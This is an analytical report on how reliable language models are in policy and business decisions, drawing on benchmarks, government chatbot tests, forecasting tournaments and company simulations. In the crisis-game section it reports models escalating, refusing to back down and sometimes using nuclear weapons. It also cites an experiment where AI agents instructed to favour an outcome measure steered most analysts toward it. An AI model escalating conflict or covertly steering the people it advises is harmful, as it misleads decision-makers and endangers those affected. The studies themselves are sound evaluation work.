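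When nobody has stated a cost, the model should point that out, but it may not. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half their cases with irrelevant text of the same length, such as how many minutes the intervention takes. When answering directly, the small models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of all cases. Training raised this to at least 85%. The researchers did not test large commercial models, but a ministry can try the same thing by deleting a cost from one of its own files.

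The probability is often the least reliable part of the calculation. The triage researchers could compare hundreds of estimates with an answer key, even if part of that key is in dispute. A government that closes its border has no such set of cases and may never learn whether the closure was needed. With so little to check against, an honest estimate might range from 5% to 40%. At a cost ratio of 5, the low end of that range is below the threshold for acting and the high end is well above it, so the government can't use the calculation to decide whether to act.

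## How reliable language models are in policy analysis and government

Governments already use language models to explain rules to the public, sort consultation responses, summarise interviews and write code for statistical analyses. These tasks are more modest than deciding whether to close a border, but advice to a minister may draw on all of them. The evidence on each task is very different, mainly because only some have an agreed right answer.

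### Answering questions about rules

Questions about rules are the easiest to test, because an official text usually contains the answer. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) uses text from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B wrote questions and answers from each page, in the style of people asking for help on online forums, producing 22,066 pairs on subjects such as benefits, tax and immigration.

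The Open Data Institute, the London research body behind the study, announced it as drawing on more than 22,000 questions, which is the size of the full collection. Seven of the eleven models answered 7,355 questions each, and the four ChatGPT models answered 500. The models relied on their training and did not search gov.uk.

The right answer was the one Qwen had written from the page. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and the researchers assumed that the rest were correct too. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then split each answer into separate claims and judged which of them the expected answer supported. Write K for the number of facts in the expected answer, M for the number of claims in the model's answer and S for the number of supported claims. Then

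precision = S/M, recall = min(S/K, 1), and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A score of 1 means that the model makes at least K claims and the expected answer supports all of them. The table gives results for five of the models, prompted without worked examples.

| Model | Mean F1 | Median F1 | Declined to answer | Average claims beyond K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
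| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

ChatGPT 5.2 had one of the highest medians but only a middling mean, so a minority of its answers must have been very poor. If 85% of its answers scored 0.95 and the rest scored zero, the mean would be 0.81 and the standard deviation 0.34, close to the reported standard deviation of 0.33. Other patterns could give similar figures, but this one fits well. If it is right, about one person in seven gets an answer containing nothing that gov.uk supports.

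The scoring may also have been too generous. If an expected answer contains 10 facts and Claude 4.5 Haiku makes 27 claims, a score of 0.87 requires the judge to count about 21 of those claims as supported by the 10 facts. Either many of the claims repeat one another or the judge accepted claims that the expected answer does not contain. Majithia and colleagues found that the judge agreed well with people on a sample of outputs, and they saw repetition in the longest answers, so repetition may be the main reason.

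The models almost never declined to answer. The program that detected refusals wrongly flagged about 0.67% of valid answers as refusals, so only Kimi K2's refusal rate clearly exceeded the program's error rate. Every question had an answer on gov.uk, so the test shows that models seldom decline answerable questions that they would get wrong, but it does not show what they do when the rules contain no answer.

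Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the quality of answers in this study varied most for specialised or less common questions. This claim is relevant to unfamiliar cases and plausible, but the study's published results do not break down scores by how common or specialised a question is, so the size of the effect is unknown. Computer Weekly also gives examples of serious errors. One answer from Llama 3.1 8B was that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. GPT-OSS-20B's answer to someone caring for a child whose parents had died was that they could claim Guardian's Allowance only if they were the guardian of a child who had died.

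Rule changes can also make a model's training out of date overnight. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) quotes an example from Britain's Department for Business and Trade, in which Google's AI summary says that setting up a charity costs £40 by post or £13 online. Since February 2026, incorporating a company has cost £124 by post or £100 online. If the lower figures were once correct, this is a concept shift, because the right answer to the same question has changed.

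### GOV.UK Chat

The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, reduces this problem by searching gov.uk for relevant passages of current guidance before it answers. A Claude model from Anthropic then writes an answer based only on those passages. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy across all topics rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest. Subject experts and automated tools marked an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published government content, so one that covered only part of a question would often fail.

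The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate covers only the questions it answered, it answered about 79% of all in-scope questions accurately (0.88 × 0.90).

Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, said the government's AI chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context", according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*. The Government Digital Service says widely used consumer chatbots score lower, but it gives no results for human advisers. Supporting the minister's claim would require asking call-centre staff the same questions and having experts mark both sets of answers without knowing which were the chatbot's. Staff can also ask a caller several questions before answering, so a fair test would need to include conversations as well as single questions.

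Dan Neidle, a tax expert, asked the chatbot whether a £1,000 rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. It replied that he would still be eligible because the scheme has no upper income limit. In fact, the scheme excludes people with an income over £100,000, so someone on exactly that amount may still qualify. A test that scored only the conclusion could have marked this answer correct, but anyone who believed there was no limit and accepted a larger rise would lose the benefit.

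Other testers found similar problems with tax questions. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer on whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But the chatbot also said that giving a house to a sister creates no capital gains tax, although the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. When someone with a £33,000 pension asked whether they must repay their winter fuel payment, it began with a confident "No", even though other income could take that person over the £35,000 limit. The advice to check came only later in the answer.

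These failures are consistent with the 90% figure. Testers who know tax law tend to pick questions near thresholds and exceptions, and most users probably ask simpler ones. LITRG found lower accuracy than the government had, but warned that its sample was small and covered only tax. People with complicated affairs would learn far more from a published score for each level of difficulty than from the average.

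The government has at least compared its tests with real use. After a quiet release in March 2026, the chatbot handled more than 15,000 questions, and Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, says that it performed as well as in the last pilot, though she gives no figures. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes continuous monitoring that sends possible failures to people for review. This monitoring could also show whether accuracy falls when a rule changes.

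### Invented citations

The best-known failure of language models in research summaries is citing sources that do not exist. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases in which AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that the consultancy Deloitte would repay part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report to the Australian government. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o.

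A few months earlier, the news site NOTUS had found that a US government report on children's health cited seven studies that do not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems. It is reasonable to suspect that a language model was used, but this has not been established.

Such cases show that invented citations can get past official review, but not how often this happens, because nobody knows how many reports officials have written with a model's help or how many of those contain undiscovered errors. An invented source is also one of the easier errors to find, since a reader can look it up. Discovering that a real study does not support the sentence citing it takes longer, and a check that only confirms each source exists will miss this error.

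### Sorting consultation responses

Models have done better where they work from supplied documents and people can check the result. Consult, a British government tool, reads responses to a public consultation, proposes themes and assigns each response to one or more of them. UKAuthority reports that the tool used OpenAI's GPT-4. Consult's first live evaluation, published in May 2025, covered a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as injections. The *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* gives an F1 score of 0.76 and finds that the tool ranked the themes almost exactly as expert reviewers did.

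The reviewers' own theme assignments were treated as correct. If the reviewers and the tool each make 100 assignments and 76 match, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.76. That means 24 of the tool's assignments are wrong and it has missed 24 of the reviewers'. The ranking can still be nearly perfect, because errors in both directions leave the totals for the large themes about the same.

When a tool sorts consultation responses by theme, an accurate ranking of the themes is less reassuring for small ones. Suppose 12 of 2,000 respondents point out that a proposed licence would accidentally ban a safe treatment, and the tool puts only 6 of their responses under the right theme. The theme ranks near the bottom either way, but it may be the most useful point in the consultation. Officials who want to hear about such problems need to search separately for unusual responses, whatever the tool's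 F1 score.

A later evaluation used responses to a call for views by the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry. According to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 when compared with human reviewers, who scored 0.74 when compared with one another. The human score shows how much reasonable people disagree about themes. Consult's higher scores do not establish that it understands the responses better than people do. If the reviewers saw the tool's suggestions before deciding, they may have accepted some that they would not have chosen themselves, which would raise their agreement with the tool but not with each other. Having reviewers assign themes without seeing the tool's output would avoid this.

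### Summarising asylum interviews

A consultation summary can still be useful with scattered errors, but an error in an asylum interview summary affects a single person's case. Britain's Home Office uses GPT-4o to summarise interview transcripts for the officials who decide asylum claims. In its pilot, staff removed 9% of the summaries because they were too inaccurate or incomplete. The department gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026.

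Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* argues that error rates have been higher since the pilot. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but bases its account on ministers' answers and official documents. The group also reports that the department's experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026.

Distribution shift could explain a rise in errors between the pilot and daily use, for example if the pilot included fewer long or badly transcribed interviews. Checkers may also have found more errors because they chose cases that already looked doubtful, or used a stricter standard than the pilot did. A sample of only 0.3% of summaries can be large enough to estimate the error rate if it contains several hundred picked at random. To find out whether the tool has become less accurate, the Home Office would have to apply the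 same marking standard to random samples from both periods.

### Building a quantitative analysis

An analyst may ask a model to find figures or write code for a statistical analysis, and either task can go wrong before anything is calculated. Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* describes one remedy for errors in finding figures, a tool called StatGPT that translates a question into a query for an official database.

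Deciding what to calculate is the harder problem. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic detect that past decisions shaped the outcomes in their data.

One of their settings is a child-welfare hotline, whose staff decide which reports to investigate. They want to know how likely a child is to be reported again if they do nothing. Past records are misleading, because an investigation often leads to help, and help lowers the chance of another report. Suppose that half of all severe cases would lead to a new report without help, compared with a fifth of mild ones, and that help cuts both rates to 10%. If staff investigated 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, the recorded rates are

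severe: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%,

mild: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 19%.

A program trained on all the records would rank the mild cases as more dangerous, and a hotline that followed it would investigate the wrong children. The program's predictions could still match the old records perfectly, so an ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the error.

One solution is to train only on the cases that staff did not investigate. Write X for the facts on file, T = 0 for no investigation, Y for the recorded outcome and Y(0) for the outcome there would have been without one. Then

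E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

The left side is the average outcome if nobody intervenes, and the right side is a quantity an analyst can calculate. They are equal only if, among cases with the same file, the choice to investigate was unrelated to the risk. That condition fails if staff investigated callers who sounded frightened but did not record that they sounded that way. The uninvestigated cases would then be safer than their files suggest, and the program would underestimate the danger.

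Zhang and Coston gave each model seven prompts asking for code, 30 times each, using data on child welfare, healthcare costs and job training. They counted a response as correct if its code used one of three accepted methods for estimating the outcome without intervention. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the responses, and nobody ran the code. On one sample, its grades agreed with an author's in 104 of 105 cases. The table gives the share of correct responses for six models tested in August 2026 and five newer ones tested in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

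| Information in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | August | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No hint | September | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | August | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | September | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method all stated | August | 99% | 100% | 99% |
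| Target, assumption and method all stated | September | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without a hint, even the newer models were unreliable. On the child-welfare problem, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code in 24 of 30 attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, and the other three in a combined 3 of 90. Nearly all of these models needed only a plain description of the setting to write suitable code, not formal notation or a named method.

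That remedy partly depends on analysts having already noticed the problem, because they must describe how past decisions affected the outcomes. The analysts most at risk are those who have not noticed it. A ministry can get some of the benefit by requiring staff to state in every request what decision the prediction will support, who acted on past cases and what they did. Staff can do this without knowing any statistics.

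The test without a hint is also slightly unfair to the models because the prompt does not specify exactly what to predict. Predicting recorded outcomes, and stating this in the response, fits one reading of the request. Without a hint, the newer models mentioned the problem but did not fix it in the code in 57% of the child-welfare responses. Most of these responses (63 of 86) warned that the code did not estimate the risk without intervention, so an analyst who read the explanation could have noticed the problem.

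Not every analyst will challenge the model, though. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which each expert analyst's AI agent was told to favour a randomly chosen outcome measure, and 92% of the analysts selected that measure. Someone who reviews a model's code therefore needs to decide what it should predict before reading the code.

The models did best on the job-training data, which researchers have used for decades to study this problem. Zhang and Coston renamed the variables and slightly altered the numbers, but they suspect that the models' training data included that research. If so, familiarity explains part of the difference between 78% and 23%. The settings also differ in other ways. For example, only about 0.9% of the patients had joined the healthcare programme, so ignoring its effect would change the average prediction very little, and correcting for it is less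 important.

### Recommending a course of action

Foreign-policy crises have no reference answers, not even disputed ones like those for medical triage, so researchers measure which actions models prefer and how consistent those preferences are. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, published in 2025 by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, tests seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances.

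Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. Models also often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. This difference may reflect bias, but a sound adviser might also give different advice to countries with different alliances and armed forces. The results most clearly show that a foreign ministry's choice of model can affect the advice it gets.

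In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, control of fictional nations in a simulation. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models often entered arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

Those models are old, but the concern applies to newer ones too. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. None ever chose to give way or withdraw, even under severe pressure, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. The setup differs from Rivera's, so the results cannot show whether models have become more or less aggressive since 2024.

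There are good reasons to doubt that these games predict how a model would advise a real government. Models in the games act as leaders, while in decision support an official reads the model's advice and can reject it. A fictional crisis may also prompt a model to continue the story like the war games and thrillers in its training data. The designers choose the scenario and often the list of possible actions, and a list with many military options makes military choices more likely. People, too, may take risks in a game that they would not take when real lives are at stake.

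*Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 study by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, partly answers this objection by comparing models with 214 national security experts in the same game, a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed in their choices, but the models could be more aggressive and differed significantly from the experts on individual actions, so the game alone does not explain everything the models did. It is unknown whether the experts would have acted the same way in a real crisis, and a model's agreement with experts does not prove that its decision is good.

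Inconsistent answers are better evidence of unreliability, because they are a problem whatever the right policy is. In 2024 Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models for free-form advice in a simulated military crisis. The advice differed in substance between attempts, and for most of the models, rewording the prompt could change it more than random variation did. If a model recommends screening travellers when a real case is worded one way and closing the border when it is worded another, an official should treat both as options to examine.

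### The CRAFT principles and Amsterdam's benchmark

Several bodies have proposed standards for government use of language models. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) sets out five principles for policymaking: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The brief contains no tests, so the table pairs each principle with evidence from other sources.

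| Principle | What it demands | What anyone has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Officials choose the tool and can still do the work without it | Nothing in the evaluations above measures whether officials keep their skills |
| Rigour | Staff check output against original sources | Error rates, but hardly ever whether the checks catch the errors |
| Accountability | A named person answers for each decision | An auditor can confirm that someone is named; model tests have no bearing on it |
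| Fairness | Groups missing from training data are not missing from the policy | Bias in models' answers, but not its effect on a finished policy |
| Transparency | The government discloses how it used the model | Open Rights Group says asylum applicants are not told about the summaries |

Most of the other principles' practical value depends on rigour, which has been only half tested. A ministry could test the other half by planting known errors in a few model-written memos, with the reviewers' prior agreement, and counting how many the reviewers find.

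Amsterdam's city government has gone further towards measuring language models. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) asked nine of the city's experts what mattered in a language model, interviewed 18 staff and surveyed 429 users of an internal chatbot. They used the answers to choose six criteria for comparing more than 30 models: factual accuracy, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. No model was best on all six.

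Honesty was added to the original list because the experts said they could accept a model that fails to answer if it is open about its limits. Samson and colleagues therefore measured separately whether a model answers correctly and whether it acknowledges what it does not know. They found that a model good at the first was not necessarily good at the second. Measuring honesty fills a gap left by the gov.uk questions, which all had answers.

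The factual questions are less suited to the city's work. They consist of about 100 questions selected from each of two general exam collections, MMLU and ARC, and machine-translated into Dutch. A model can do well on them without being able to answer questions about Amsterdam's parking permits. The experts also wanted tests of how well models answer from the city's own documents. These would be the most relevant tests for a city considering a tool like GOV.UK Chat, but the first version does not include them.

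### Which studies measured distribution shift

Measuring distribution shift requires results from at least two sets of cases and some knowledge of how the sets differ. Most studies of language models in government measured errors on only one set.

| Evidence | What it compared | Did it measure shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Majithia and colleagues | Eleven models on gov.uk questions | No, only errors |
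| GOV.UK Chat | Pilot and live use | It checked for a change but published no figures for live use |
| Consult | Tool and reviewers, in two consultations | No, only disagreement with reviewers |
| Asylum summaries | Pilot and live use | Possibly, but the samples may not be comparable |
| Zhang and Coston | Seven prompts and three subjects | Partly: it measured the effect of missing information, and familiarity may explain some differences between subjects |
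| Jensen and colleagues; Rivera and colleagues; Payne | Models' choices in invented crises | No, only preferences and behaviour |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Repeated and reworded crises | Partly: it measured changes in advice, with no right answer |
| Samson and colleagues | More than 30 models in Dutch | No, only performance in Dutch |

None of them compared accuracy on familiar government cases with accuracy on equally difficult unfamiliar ones. GOV.UK Chat is unusually well suited to this comparison because the government knows when each rule changes. Testers could write pairs of equally difficult questions, one about a rule that changed in the past month and one about a rule that has stood for years, and have experts mark the answers without knowing which rules are new. If the chatbot did clearly worse on the recent changes, testers could check whether its search had found the new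 guidance, which would show whether the fault lay in the search or in the model's use of what it found.

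## How reliable language models are in executive decisions

Suppose a maker of insulation panels is considering buying a smaller rival for 40 million euros. Its directors may face only a handful of such choices in a decade. The result will take years to appear and will depend on energy prices and how well managers merge the two firms, as well as on the decision. A few people may know why the rival's founder wants to sell, but no document records it. As with the ministry's insulation scheme, nobody will see what would have happened under a different decision.

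With so few decisions, it is hard to tell skill from luck. Over ten decisions, a manager who makes the right choice 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting five or fewer right, and one who tosses a coin has about a 17% chance of getting seven or more right. A model's recommendations are just as hard to judge from a short record, so researchers score something easier to measure.

| Substitute | What supplies the right answer | What it leaves out |
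|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that resolve | The event itself, weeks or months later | Which options to consider, and what the firm's own decision would change |
| Expert ratings | The opinions of investors or managers | Whether the experts are right |
| Business simulations | The rules of a program | Anything the designers did not think of |
| Experiments with working professionals | A task with a known answer, or graders | Real stakes and long-term results |

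### The Nvidia experiment

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked nearly 300 managers and executives for a forecast that could soon be checked: the share price of Nvidia, the chip maker. According to Çelebi's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025), participants saw a chart of the recent price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly split them into two groups. One discussed the forecast with peers, while the other consulted ChatGPT and was told not to talk to anyone. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

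The ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by an average of $5.11, and the discussion group lowered its forecasts by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than its original ones, while the discussion group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give a price with decimals, and the discussion group became less likely to. The researchers treated the use of decimals as a sign of overconfidence.

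The experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of advice move opinions in different directions, because people were assigned to the groups at random and the groups started with similar expectations. It is much weaker evidence about accuracy, since every forecast was about the same share over the same month. If both groups had first forecast an average of $140 (an invented figure), the revised averages would be $145.11 for the ChatGPT group and $137.80 for the discussion group. The discussion group's average would be closer if the price ended at $130, and the ChatGPT group's would be closer if it ended at $150. Having three hundred participants provides many measurements of how advice changes a forecast, but only one test of whether the change helps. Repeating the experiment with 50 shares in different months would be a much better test of accuracy.

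The experiment had no group that revised its forecasts without ChatGPT or discussion, so the gap between the groups could reflect harm from ChatGPT, benefit from discussion, or both. The use of decimals in a forecast is also a doubtful measure of confidence, because someone may copy a price such as $142.35 from the screen. Asking participants for a range with an 80% chance of containing the price would have been more informative. The version of ChatGPT they used had no live market data, unlike many later systems.

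Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT extended the past rise into the future, that its detailed answers impressed people, and that discussion made people more cautious. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) separately supports the first explanation. It found that language models overestimate how much recent trends in share prices will continue, even though individual returns tend to reverse. The models were also too optimistic, and the ranges they forecast were too narrow. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), changing the prompt reduced the tendency to extend trends only modestly.

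Executives have the same faults, sometimes more severely. An earlier, 2024 version of the stock-return study compares GPT-4 with company executives who were surveyed for ranges that should have contained the market's return 80% of the time. Their ranges contained it 36% of the time, and GPT-4's were much better calibrated. A biased model may therefore still give better forecasts than the person consulting it.

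Models can also give different advice about the same companies. Boing Boing's *Harvard: ChatGPT has a "foreign bias" on stock picks* describes research by Charles Wang of Harvard Business School on about 5,000 Chinese firms. ChatGPT forecast share prices 12.5% higher than DeepSeek did, and its errors were 13% larger. The suggested reason is that ChatGPT's training data contained little of the negative coverage in Chinese media. If so, asking ChatGPT to reason more carefully would not have supplied the missing news.

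### Forecasting against skilled humans

Results on a wider range of questions are more favourable. ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, the answers cannot be in the training data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a Brier loss of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better.

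By July 2026 the gap had largely closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy between superforecasters and the leading system, from the start-up Cassi AI, gave a p-value of 0.41. The results would also fit a modest advantage for either side, so they do not prove equality. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* says that the newest models at that time had answered none of the same questions. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

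Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update more often. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, but it also raises a problem that matters for business use. On some questions, forecasters see the current prediction market price, which reflects what other people already think. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, and found none that demonstrably beat the price it was given.

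No prediction market covers whether the panel maker's purchase will succeed. If a system's accuracy comes partly from prediction market prices, its score will overstate how accurately it answers questions about a single firm. The panel maker could check this by asking the system to forecast the company's sales, staff departures and delivery dates, then comparing the forecasts with the results.

Live tournaments also compare models with human forecasters. In February 2026, *Metaculus Launches FutureEval to Track AI Forecasting Accuracy* (Metaculus, 2026) stated that models were not yet better than Metaculus's professional forecasters. On 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written before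 the final result by someone who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. Tournaments are still better evidence than tests on past events, which *AI forecasting in 2026* treats as unreliable because information about the outcome often leaks into them.

The leading forecasting systems also differ from an ordinary chatbot. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems, so the chatbot an executive uses may not match a tournament winner.

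Most executive decisions also need a conditional forecast, such as how likely sales are to fall if the firm raises its prices. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasting questions. Experts there expected gradual improvement but still thought top superforecasters were better.

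A correct conditional forecast can still mislead, as the child-welfare hotline's records could. Firms often cut prices because demand is weakening, so sales may usually fall after a price cut even if the cut itself helps.

### Picking the best ventures

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested a task closer to investment, predicting which of 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. All the projects had launched after the models' training ended. The researchers collected the forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and registered them before the results were known.

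The models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. Together, 346 managers made the same comparisons, three per person, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects. Everyone worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The models averaged about 0.51. The three investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Gemini put about 79% of pairs in the right order. For the best investor, the paper gives 67% in its results and 60% elsewhere, but 67% fits a correlation of 0.45 better.

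This is strong evidence that models can judge some new ventures well, but the size of their lead over skilled investors is uncertain. The difference between Gemini and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, and three investors are too few to represent their profession. A model, GPT-5, wrote the summaries, which left out comments and money raised so far, and there was no opportunity to question a founder, as there usually is. The models did somewhat worse on a second set of 26 projects, in which no humans took part.

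For an investor, finding the few big successes matters more than ranking the failures correctly. The managers' five combined picks raised 85% as much as the true top five, while the best investor's five raised 50%. But the largest project raised $481,926, about 41% of the top five's total, so anyone who left it out could reach at most 59%. The gap between good and poor pickers may therefore come largely from whether they picked that one project.

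Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. Csaszar and colleagues warn that human review can add errors when a model is already much better at a task. But they identified the best model only after seeing the results, and an executive has to choose one beforehand. General benchmarks may not help much with that choice, since Claude models ranked near the bottom of the language models in this study despite strong scores elsewhere. Averaging several models may be a sensible precaution, even if it never beats the model that turns out to be best.

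Comparing models with experts does not test their judgments against outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar et al., 2024) reports a 52% correlation between models' and venture capitalists' ratings of startup pitches. In *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*, Katcharovski and Maxwell (2025) used scores produced by a language model to predict, with 85% accuracy, whether private investors would accept a deal. They also cite evidence that the scoring method, when people apply it, is more accurate than the investors' own decisions. Matching those decisions is therefore a poor target for finding successful companies.

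### Running a simulated company

Simulations can test how models handle a long series of connected decisions. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put models in charge of a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The models set prices, advertised, funded research and negotiated with customers, while competitors improved and the economy changed. Each of the 16 models made three attempts.

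| Manager | Final cash in best attempt | Attempts ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
| Simple fixed rules, no language model | $15.8 million | Not reported |

The first three were the only models that ever finished with more money than they started with, and 25 of the 48 attempts ended in bankruptcy. A real company has only one attempt, so a model's best result out of three would mislead an owner about what to expect. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one attempt but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. The comparison with fixed rules is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers tried many versions of the rules in the simulator and kept the best. Still, a company could reasonably ask whether a spreadsheet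 would do the job before using a model to manage anything.

In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight companies competed in the same market. GPT-6 Astra gained an average of about $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. A company run by fixed rules lost $47,000, and the other five models lost more. Each average covers 24 results, so it is more dependable than a best attempt. The two simulations differ too much to show whether newer models are better. A company's results also depended on its rivals, as they would in business. When Sol replaced the fixed rules, the company it ran did $132,000 better, but the other seven together did $221,000 worse.

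Models have beaten people in some simulations. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on an exercise about investing in new battery technology, and according to Csaszar and colleagues' summary, the models beat human players. Business schools use the exercise widely, so some of the training data may discuss how to play it. In a Cambridge experiment with a simulated car industry, GPT-4o did better than 344 students and bank managers on key figures but performed poorly when the market suffered shocks, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. GPT-4o is an older model, but those shocks are the part of the game most like an unfamiliar decision.

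### How people use the advice

The final decision also depends on the person, who may reject right advice or accept wrong advice. Consider a decision with two options. Let m be the model's accuracy, u the share of its right answers that the person rejects, and c the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. Then

final accuracy = m × (1 − u) + (1 − m) × c.

If a model is right 80% of the time, and a director rejects 10% of its right answers and corrects 25% of its wrong ones, the final accuracy is 0.72 + 0.05 = 77%, which is worse than the model alone. The director improves on the model only if the share of wrong answers corrected is more than m/(1 − m) times the share of right answers rejected, where m is the model's accuracy. That threshold is 4 times for a model that is right 80% of the time, and 19 times for one that is right 95% of the time. As models improve, human review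 helps only if reviewers become much better at telling which answers are wrong.

Research on people working with AI fits this calculation. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly from decision tasks. Combining the two tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of the experiments predate today's language models.

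In a 2023 field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly gave some of 758 consultants access to GPT-4 (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*). On 18 tasks such as developing ideas for a new product, those with access completed 12.2% more, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better.

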